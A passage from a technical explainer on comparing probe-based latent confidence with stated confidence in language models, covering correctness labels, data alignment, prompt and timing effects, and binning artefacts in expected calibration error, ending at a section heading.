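# Choosing a metric to compare latent and expressed confidence in language models

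## Latent and expressed confidence, and what a metric can say about them

A confidence signal for a language model is a number that estimates the chance that one of the model's answers is correct. With a usable signal, a system can withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person to check. Researchers obtain the number in two main ways. They can ask the model how sure it is and use its reply unchanged, which gives expressed confidence, or they can train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer is correct, which gives latent confidence. Both methods appear together at least as early as *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which tried a trained add-on to the model and a plain question in words. The paper found no major gains from the question in early experiments and continued with the add-on.

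Whether latent or expressed confidence looks better depends a good deal on the metric. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same 3,020 sampled forecasts from an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The two signals were practically tied at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, but the latent signal's error against the observed success rate was less than half as large. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found a different pattern in the Qwen2.5 family of open-weight models. The expressed signal had the lowest calibration error of the three tested (the third was agreement among repeated answers) but was the worst at telling right answers from wrong. These results are compatible because the metrics measure different things, but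 a reader who sees only one of the numbers can easily get the wrong idea about the model.

### Obtaining the signals for one question

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. In the simplest version it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

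where $h$ is the hidden state, $\sigma$ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights $w$ and constant $b$ come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built their probe this way. They ran a question and a candidate answer through the model, trained a probe on the hidden states of each layer, and kept the layer that did best on a development set. Sarfati and colleagues instead pooled hidden states across many tokens, on the grounds that no single position retains everything useful.

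Expressed confidence can be measured without access to the model's internals. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 models answer questions and rate their own answers from 0 (no belief) to 10 (full confidence), then divided the ratings by ten. Other researchers ask for a percentage, or for a verbal label such as "fairly confident", which they must convert to a number.

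A model's expressed confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it, so a measurement under one prompt may not hold under another. Ghosh and colleagues put the same questions to their models in three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels, and an option to pass, with a penalty for wrong answers. No two formats had a rank correlation above 0.25. In the integer format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on more than a quarter of those questions when passing was an option.

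Token-probability confidence is a third signal, and it often stands in for latent confidence in published comparisons. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, so it has already put a probability on each token of its own answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer $a$ to the question $q$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

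Longer answers tend to get smaller products because they have more factors, so many researchers use the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product, instead. For multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues used the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of the available options sum to 1. All these measures come from the model's output layer and need no training. They depend on an answer's wording as well as its claim. For example, "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them.

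A hybrid called P(True) shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True".

An example from Gekhman and colleagues shows how far apart these numbers can lie. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. By token probability "BMW" scored 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. P(True) came to 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was 0.465, and no wrong candidate scored above 0.065. (Gekhman and colleagues tried stated confidence too, and dropped it because it performed poorly in their setting.)

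Token probability is not a ground truth for checking the confidence a model states. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between the two on individual questions across their classification tasks, but we can't tell from that figure which one is wrong. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that, in models tuned on human feedback, the stated numbers were typically better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with half the error.

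What a confidence estimate means also depends on when it is taken. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that confidence stated before the model starts reasoning estimates its chance of solving the question at all, while confidence stated afterwards concerns the particular answer it gave. The same distinction applies to a probe, which can read the hidden states at the end of the question or at the end of the answer.

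### The correctness label

Scoring any of these signals requires a correctness label for each answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The share of 1s among the evaluated answers is the base rate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the established criteria: exact match with a reference in question answering, unit tests in coding, and a verified final answer in mathematics. Free-form answers are harder to label. Sarfati and colleagues used a second language model as the judge, since strict string matching would mark "the FBI" wrong if the reference gave the full name.

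To count as latent confidence, a signal should also come from a probe that has learned to predict correctness. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained their probe to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would differ in meaning. Agreement among answers is related to correctness, but a model can make the same mistake ten times, so their probe's signal is at best an approximation of latent confidence.

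### What the comparison is for

The language model's weights don't change while the probe trains, so if the probe predicts errors on questions it has never seen, the information it relies on must already be present in the model's hidden states. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information. A reliable stated confidence would show that the information reaches the model's behaviour, where a user without access to hidden states can act on it.

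When a probe predicts a model's accuracy well but the model's stated confidence does not, one possible explanation is that the model has the information and fails to report it. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for this explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They took hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B under a prompt that never mentioned confidence and trained a linear probe to predict how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts. The probe's output correlated with that success rate at 0.80. A second probe, trained to predict the model's stated confidence, also worked, but it relied on an almost unrelated direction in the hidden states (the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04). They interpret this to mean that the model's statements about its confidence are based on the wrong signal.

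Gekhman and colleagues found that their probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than any external score did, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The external scores were token probabilities and P(True), so this gap is weak evidence for the same conclusion about stated confidence. The gap also varied a lot, from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama.

Probe results also call for caution because a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe that compares answers to many different questions can do well just by recognising the hard ones. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a confidence probe on a 4-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance) of about 0.81, while a classifier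 that used only features of the text reached about 0.78. Token probability can also outperform a probe. For the code model Qwen2.5-Coder, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for the log-probability of the completion.

Some errors may hardly show up in the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that come from a strong but misleading association, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, from errors where the model has little information to draw on. For Llama, methods based on internal signals detected the second kind with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the first kind with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject, true or not.

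Stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found in four models that stated confidence was substantially better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than at predicting whether the answer was right. Stated confidence that scores badly against correctness labels could still accurately reflect something else, such as the model's commitment to its answer.

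If a probe predicts correctness better than both the text and the token probabilities, the hidden states carry usable information about correctness that those sources lack. That result does not show that the model "knows" it is wrong. Even the more limited conclusion about usable information depends on the metric used to compare the probe with the other two sources.

### Calibration and discrimination

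A signal is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct. For example, 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.70 are correct. A signal discriminates if it gives correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. Two extreme cases show that a signal can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions and got 600 of them right, so the base rate is 0.60. A signal that assigns 0.60 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 60% of those answers are correct. But it is useless for deciding which answers to check, because they all have the same score.

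Now suppose a signal is 0.99 for each of the 600 correct answers and 0.98 for each of the 400 wrong ones. It ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so a cut-off between the two values would separate them perfectly. But the values are badly off as probabilities, because answers at 0.98 should be right almost every time and here they are all wrong.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a signal and a dataset together. For example, the constant report of 0.60 is no longer calibrated on harder questions with a base rate of 0.30, although the signal hasn't changed.

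*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a small study, with about 100 items per condition, in which the average stated confidence of the image-reading model Qwen2-VL stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In one low-light condition, the model's accuracy was only 0.22. Confidence of about 0.87 would seem reasonable on easy images, but it was far too high for these.

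The low calibration error that Ghosh and colleagues found for stated confidence has a similar cause. The base rate on their matched answers was about 0.28. After they adjusted stated confidence to fit observed accuracy, it never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten groups of questions. Because it stayed close to the average, it was rarely far wrong, but it was also rarely informative.

### A worked example

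Real signals fall between the extremes. In an invented example, both signals are available for each of the same 1,000 answers, 600 of which are correct.

| Signal | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed | 0.65 | 800 | 520 | 0.65 |
| Expressed | 0.40 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Latent | 0.99 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| Latent | 0.90 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |
| Latent | 0.60 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 |

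Expressed confidence exactly matches the share of correct answers in each group, but 800 of the answers are in a single group. Latent confidence is too high in every row, and far too high in the lower two. However, its groups differ much more in accuracy, from 0.90 down to 0.15.

Expressed confidence is perfectly calibrated in the example, which makes the disagreement between metrics easier to see, but in most models it is less well calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that high values were common even on wrong answers. The table also doesn't show which latent group each answer in an expressed group falls into, but this doesn't affect the four metrics, because each scores one signal at a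 time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, giving larger bins more weight. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its label of 1 or 0, so both calibration and discrimination affect it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Accuracy at coverage is the share of answers that are correct when the system answers only a given fraction of the questions, those with the highest confidence. Halving every latent value in the table changes ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC or accuracy at coverage.

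## Preparing the data so that both signals are scored on the same answers

In the worked example, each of the 1,000 answers has a correctness label, a stated confidence and a probe score. In real experiments, some of these values are usually missing, and the ones that remain may not describe the same answer. A gap between two metrics can then come entirely from data preparation.

It helps to keep one row per answer, with the question's identifier, the exact text of the answer, the label and both scores. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) use an alignment rule that requires both scores and the label to refer to the same model answer to the same question. Collecting the signals in separate runs easily breaks this rule. When Kim and Kang asked their models the same questions with and without a request for a probability, the two answers differed in wording on 59.5% of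 questions.

Another way to break the rule is to compute the token probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. Kim and Kang did this deliberately, using the prompt that had produced the model's answers. The average score fell from 0.732 to 0.273, but AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. AUROC probably rose because the reference string reveals the right answer, which no deployed system would have.

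The wording of an answer can affect how much confidence a model states in it. On TriviaQA, models' stated confidence in a correct answer was 0.114 higher on average when the answer was given in its standard form than when it was given under an alternative name.

### Missing and unreadable reports

A probe returns a score for every answer, but a program has to extract the stated confidence from the model's reply, and sometimes the reply contains no number. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how often this happens in small open-weight models. They asked each model 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, using several prompt wordings, and then asked for its confidence as a decimal. The share of Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies with a readable number was as follows.

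| Benchmark | Baseline wording | Reordered instruction | Three examples added | No explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.002 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.988 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.046 | 0.346 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.206 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.424 | 0.996 | 0.286 | 0.952 |

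The table's average is 0.66, but hardly any of its cells are close to that. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the values in the baseline column to between 0.10 and 0.78. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination below 0.80 from their averages for stated confidence, because the readable replies may not represent the rest. The exact threshold made little difference. On MMLU-Pro, moving it between 0.70 and 0.90 changed the models' average overconfidence by at most 0.020.

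The parser also affects how many replies can be scored. In their main experiment, Kim and Kang accepted any standalone number between 0 and 1 if the expected label was missing, and they kept at least 89.8% of replies in every setting. In a variant with a scale from 0 to 100, they required the label and kept 25.9% of the replies from Llama-3-8B and at least 99.1% from each of the other models.

Dropping unreadable replies is harmless only if they resemble the readable ones. Kim and Kang's figure of 89.8% came from a dataset where long answers often hit the length limit before stating a confidence, and long answers may well be wrong more often. Suppose that in the worked example, 200 of the 280 wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0.65 have no readable report. Dropping them leaves 600 answers in the 0.65 group, of which 520 (87%) are correct. A perfectly calibrated signal now looks underconfident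 by 0.22 in its largest group, and the base rate has risen from 0.60 to 0.75. If the researcher still scores the probe on all 1,000 answers, its base rate stays at 0.60, so the two signals are scored at different base rates.

Researchers should settle the parsing rule before they compute any metric, and drop an answer for both signals or for neither. The dropped answers still have labels, so researchers can check whether their base rate differs from that of the remaining answers. If the finished system must act on every answer, it makes more sense to keep the replies that can't be parsed and count them as abstentions.

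Correctness labels can go wrong in the same way. Karmakar and Chatterjee's default scorer looked for the chosen option at the start of the reply. When they asked five models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, the replies began with words like "The" or "Let", and average accuracy was 0.142. They then had each model follow the same reasoning with a single letter as its final answer, and accuracy was 0.808. A signal that averages 0.80 would look badly overconfident with the first labels and about right with the second.

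Limiting the length of answers can do similar damage. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that 60.6% of answers to grade-school mathematics problems counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the parser could read were correct.

### The context and moment of measurement

The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them. Kim and Kang tested how much this affects the comparison with stated confidence. They had five open-weight models answer questions from four datasets (20 model-dataset combinations), and prompted for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then held each answer, its stated confidence and its label fixed, and recomputed only the token probability (as a geometric mean) in two contexts. In the bare context, the answer followed the question and the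 word "Answer". In the original context, it followed the full prompt that had produced it.

The gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probability averaged 0.304 in size in the bare context. Switching to the original context changed the gap by an average of 0.287 and reversed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. A table of averages would have hidden these changes, because gains in some combinations cancelled losses in others and left the mean ECE of token probability at 0.309 in one context and 0.308 in the other.

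The ECE rose in some combinations and fell in others because the token scores went from mostly below the models' accuracy to above it. Their mean was 0.149 in the bare context, where they were below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and 0.732 in the original context, where they were above it in all 20. The higher scores tended to lower the ECE where the model was mostly right, but never did where it was mostly wrong.

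The average AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 with the bare context to 0.757 with the original context, while stated confidence stayed at 0.702. A researcher scoring the same answers would therefore conclude that stated confidence discriminates better if they used the bare context, but that token probability does if they used the original.

Most of this shift came from the instruction to give a short answer and nothing else. Adding that instruction moved the average AUROC gap from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token probability. The full confidence prompt moved it slightly further, to 0.055. A paper therefore needs to say more about its baseline prompt than that it did not ask for confidence.

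By comparison, how ECE was estimated hardly mattered. Replacing the usual ten bins with three other estimators changed the gap by 0.005 to 0.027 on average in the bare context, although binning can distort an individual ECE value. The definition of the token score deserves more attention. On multiple-choice questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the raw probability of the chosen option with that probability rescaled over the valid options. Their ECEs differed by 0.149 on average, and by 0.825 in one case.

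Kim and Kang did not test probes, but hidden states also depend on the preceding text. The safest choice is therefore to read them under the same prompt that produced the answer, and to keep that prompt in deployment.

The timing of the confidence measurement needs the same care. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they attempted a question and again after they had seen their own answer.

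| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

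Claude's confidence on logic puzzles scored worse on both metrics when it reported that confidence after seeing an answer, and its Brier score also rose from 0.316 to 0.456. Kale suggests that long reasoning can sometimes produce false certainty. Elsewhere, confidence reported after the answer was usually better, though only slightly on trivia.

Measuring the two signals at different moments can by itself determine which one scores higher. In mathematics, Claude's earlier reports are at chance level and its later reports reach 0.791, so a probe at the end of the answer could look better than Claude's reports only because it was compared with the earlier ones.

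The reading position matters for probes too. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested one probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question and another that reads it at the end of the answer. On the science questions of SciQ, the question probe had the lower ECE (0.06 against 0.15), and the answer probe had the higher AUROC (0.75 against 0.68). Stated confidence also had an ECE of 0.15, so latent confidence was clearly better calibrated than stated confidence when read at the end of the question, but only equally calibrated when read at the end of the answer.

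### What the probe learned to predict

The training labels determine what a probe's output means. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) trains a linear probe to predict whether a problem belongs to a "hard" category. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) compares its probe's output with the share of correct answers over repeated attempts. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe on agreement among sampled answers. None of these outputs estimates the chance that one particular answer is correct. A difficulty probe that receives only the problem must give the same score to right and wrong answers to that problem, so its failure to separate them is not evidence about what the hidden states contain.

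A probe trained on correctness labels may still rely on simpler cues. The standard check is to train a second classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and data splits, and see how much the probe improves on it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used four such baselines, the strongest of which also received each question's topic and expected difficulty. The probe read the hidden state just before the answer began. For Qwen3-1.7B, it beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, which was within the variation between data splits. On the PopQA trivia questions, the margin was 4.4 points for that model and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Small margins are also somewhat suspect because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

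The check is only as good as the text classifier. In *Operational Proto-Introspection*, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same tokens reached 0.641, which would suggest that the hidden states hold a good deal more than the text. But a fine-tuned language model that read the same text reached 0.770. (Even this comparison is fragile. When the author took the first final answer in each reply as the one to label, the fine-tuned reader dropped to 0.523 and the probe reached 0.777.)

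### Easy and hard questions in one pool

A signal can do well on a mixed set of questions without any information about the answers. Xia and colleagues show this by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question has its own success probability $p$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their estimator assigns each question's $p$ to all ten of its answers, right or wrong.

This estimator is perfectly calibrated, since a share $p$ of the answers with score $p$ is correct. (The simulated ECE was 0.01.) For one question, the expected squared error is

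$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

and the average over all questions gives the Brier score:

$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.17.$$

For AUROC, note that correct answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions. The scores of correct answers have density $2p$, and the share of wrong answers with a score below $p$ is $2p - p^2$. The chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one is therefore

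$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

The estimator can do no better than chance at choosing between two answers to the same question, even though all three results look good. The AUROC of 0.83 also depends on how much the success probabilities vary across questions. If they ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, the same calculation would give an AUROC of about 0.57.

Expressed confidence in the worked example could be a case of this. Suppose the 800 answers at 0.65 come from an easy dataset and the 200 at 0.40 from a hard one. Over all 1,000 answers the signal has an AUROC of 0.58, but only because it separates the two datasets. Within each dataset it is constant, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5.

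Real probes show a milder version of the problem. On a second set of logic questions in *Operational Proto-Introspection*, a probe using only the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.683, while a baseline combining token probabilities with simple facts about the question, such as its length and proof depth, had 0.681. The probe did capture something the baseline missed, because it scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question, against 52% for the baseline. However, a word-frequency classifier reached 75% on the same pairs.

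Pooling benchmarks can also hide opposite results on calibration. On the difficult MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that stated confidence had a higher ECE than token probability in all five of their main models, by 0.286 to 0.582. On the four easier benchmarks, the difference was mostly near zero or negative. Which signal looked better calibrated in a pooled comparison would therefore depend partly on how many questions came from each benchmark.

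The remedy is to report each metric within each dataset as well as overall, and within each question that has several answers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* regresses difficulty, problem source and several measures of length and format out of the probe's log odds before computing AUROC. Such a correction isn't always appropriate, because a system that passes doubtful questions to a person benefits from knowing which ones are hard. The overall figure is relevant there, but it is misleading as evidence that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

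### Splitting and resampling by question

When there are several answers to each question, a random split of the answers puts some questions in both the training and the test data. The probe can then recognise a question and reproduce how often the model got it right. *Operational Proto-Introspection* reports that a leak of this kind inflated its author's earlier results, because related rows from the same source item had ended up on both sides of the split. To prevent it, researchers should assign whole questions to one side, and use only the training side to choose the layer and other settings. They then score the probe, the text classifier and stated confidence on the same test questions. (The probe keeps the advantage of having learned from labels, which recalibration can partly offset.)

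The last step is to find out whether the difference between the signals could be due to chance. A paired bootstrap does this by resampling the test set. Each round draws as many questions as the test set contains, with replacement, and takes all their answers together with the labels and both scores. For a metric $M$, round $b$ gives the difference

$$\Delta_b = M_b(\text{latent}) - M_b(\text{expressed}).$$

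The interval is the middle 95% of these differences after many rounds (Kim and Kang used 10,000). Each round scores both signals on the same questions, so an unusually hard sample affects both scores, and much of its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

If there are several answers per question, resampling individual answers would make the interval too narrow, because answers to the same question are not independent. In the worked example, the base rate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.015 if the 1,000 answers come from 1,000 different questions. If they were ten answers to each of 100 questions, and all ten were always right or wrong together, the standard error would be about 0.049.

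Kim and Kang's study had one answer per question, and the intervals still changed the count of reversals. By raw AUROC, the better signal differed between the bare and the original context in 13 of the 20 combinations. Only 8 remained when they required the interval to exclude zero in both contexts.

A bootstrap captures only the uncertainty from sampling the questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee note that their intervals do not cover other models, datasets or ways of asking for confidence. They recommend testing any claim about stated confidence with at least two differently built prompts. In their data, the main findings held under the second prompt, but the effect sizes changed. Llama-3.2-3B's average overconfidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.600 to 0.316, although only one wording of the task still had enough readable replies to count.

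## Expected calibration error and its binning artefacts

Once every answer has a label and both scores, most comparisons start with expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation divides the range from 0 to 1 into $B$ intervals, or bins, and sorts the answers into them by confidence. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, with a mean confidence of $\text{conf}_b$ and a share $\text{acc}_b$ of correct answers, then

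$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|.$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. Empty bins have no weight.

In the worked example, expressed confidence has an ECE of 0 because 65% of the answers given with 0.65 confidence are correct, as are 40% of those given with 0.40. Latent confidence differs from accuracy in every group.

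| Latent confidence | Share of answers | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.090 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.285. More than half of it comes from the 300 answers with a confidence of 0.90, of which only 40% are correct.

Both results are the same for any bins that keep equal values together. Ten bins of equal width may put 0.90 and 0.99 in the same bin, which then has a mean confidence of 0.956 and an accuracy of 0.713. Its contribution of 0.195 is the sum of the two it replaces, because latent confidence is too high in both groups and the errors don't cancel. When a signal is too high everywhere or too low everywhere, ECE is the size of the difference between mean confidence and the base rate, here 0.885 − 0.600. *ConfidenceBench* (2026)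 reports the signed difference next to ECE, because ECE alone doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Real signals rarely give such stable results. A signal's true calibration error is the average distance between its confidence values and the probability that an answer with that confidence is correct. Nobody can observe this probability, so ECE uses the share of correct answers in each bin instead. This substitution causes several artefacts, which affect a continuous probe score differently from a stated confidence.

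### Chance gaps in small bins

Take a perfectly calibrated signal and a bin of $m$ answers, each correct with probability $p$. The share of correct answers in the bin still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. If the share is roughly normally distributed, the expected gap is

$$E\,\left|\text{acc}_b - p\right| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi m}}.$$

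Suppose both signals are perfectly calibrated on 300 answers, with $p$ near 0.7 throughout. The probe's scores are continuous and spread evenly over 15 bins of 20 answers each, which gives an expected ECE of about 0.08. The model states only two confidence values, equally often, so its answers fall into two bins of 150 and the expected ECE is about 0.03. The probe looks worse by 0.05 only because its scores occupy more bins.

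The table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated signal under the same assumptions for other numbers of answers and bins.

| Equally filled bins | 300 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

Even the ECE of zero in the worked example is partly due to how the example was constructed. If expressed confidence were perfectly calibrated, a new sample of 1,000 answers with the same two confidence values would still have an ECE of about 0.016.

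In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with a realistic distribution of scores. They drew a million samples of 200 images each and computed the error with 15 equal-width bins, the most popular choice. The estimated error was systematically far above zero. They found that this upward bias grows as a signal gets closer to perfect calibration, so it distorts a comparison most when both signals are well calibrated.

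The paired bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. It measures how much an estimate varies, but the chance gaps are present in every resample, so the interval for the difference between the signals can exclude zero even if both are perfectly calibrated. The bias may also explain why, in Ghosh and colleagues' data, the probe's disadvantage against stated confidence grew from 0.001 with 10 bins to 0.013 with 15.

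### Stated values on the edge of a bin

Models tend to state round numbers, and bin edges are often round numbers too. Suppose a model states 0.80 for 500 answers, of which 70% are correct, and 0.85 for another 500, of which 95% are correct. Its confidence is 0.10 too high in the first group and 0.10 too low in the second.

If the bins include their lower edge, both values fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. The mean confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.825, so the ECE is 0. If the bins include their upper edge instead, 0.80 falls in the bin below, which separates the two groups and makes the ECE 0.10. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) includes the upper edge, but software can follow either rule. Floating-point rounding can also change which bin a value falls into. Three times 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a stated 0.30 may fall below an edge that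 should equal it.

This artefact mainly affects expressed confidence. Few probe scores lie exactly on a bin edge, so the rule for assigning edge values to bins hardly affects them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from three datasets. The models used only 15 to 28 different values, and the three most frequent values covered between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. Changing from 10 bins to 20 shifted ECE by up to about 13%.

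Dai and Wang conclude that ECE becomes unreliable for such signals because most bins are sparse or empty. This seems too pessimistic about the common values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. That value alone contributes about 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.14 to the model's ECE of 0.15, and it rests on hundreds of answers per dataset. Empty bins don't affect ECE, but the choice of bins is a problem because it determines which common values are grouped together. With 10 or 15 equal-width bins, 95 and 100 share the top bin, but 20 bins that include their upper edges separate them.

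### Errors that cancel within a bin

The example with 0.80 and 0.85 shows how overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also show that for any choice of bins, a continuous signal can have a binned error of 0 and a true calibration error of at least 0.49, because it is overconfident on half of each bin and underconfident on the other half.

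Binning tends to favour the probe because overconfidence at some scores can cancel underconfidence at others in the same bin. A bin from 0.7 to 0.8 may contain a hundred different probe scores but only one or two stated confidence values, and this cancellation can't occur in a bin with a single value.

Cancellation requires accuracy to be above confidence in one part of a bin and below it in another, so it won't much lower the measured error of a probe that is clearly overconfident over most of its range. It can lower the measured error of a nearly calibrated signal a lot, because that signal's small errors may change direction several times. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier trained on ImageNet and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

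A rise in ECE with more bins is hard to interpret, however, because smaller bins also produce larger chance gaps. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, analyse the two effects together. For equal-width bins, they show that the expected distance between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}},$$

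where $L$ limits how quickly accuracy can change as confidence changes. The first term covers what is lost by averaging within bins and the second covers chance. More bins shrink the first term and enlarge the second, and the best compromise has a number of bins proportional to $n^{1/3}$. Eight times as many answers therefore justify only twice as many bins, and they halve the bound.

If accuracy changes no faster than confidence ($L = 1$), the bound is smallest at about 15 bins for 300 answers and 23 bins for 1,000. These bin counts minimise a worst-case bound, so they may not be the best choice for a particular signal. The analysis also assumes continuous scores, so it applies to a probe but not to a model that mostly states 90, 95 or 100.

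Futami and Fujisawa also note that ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error, even on average. For a probe, chance differences between confidence and accuracy within a bin raise ECE, while overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel within a bin lower it. The net effect depends on the number of answers and bins. Both effects matter less for stated confidence when it takes only a few values and no two values share a bin.

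### Bins of equal width or equal size

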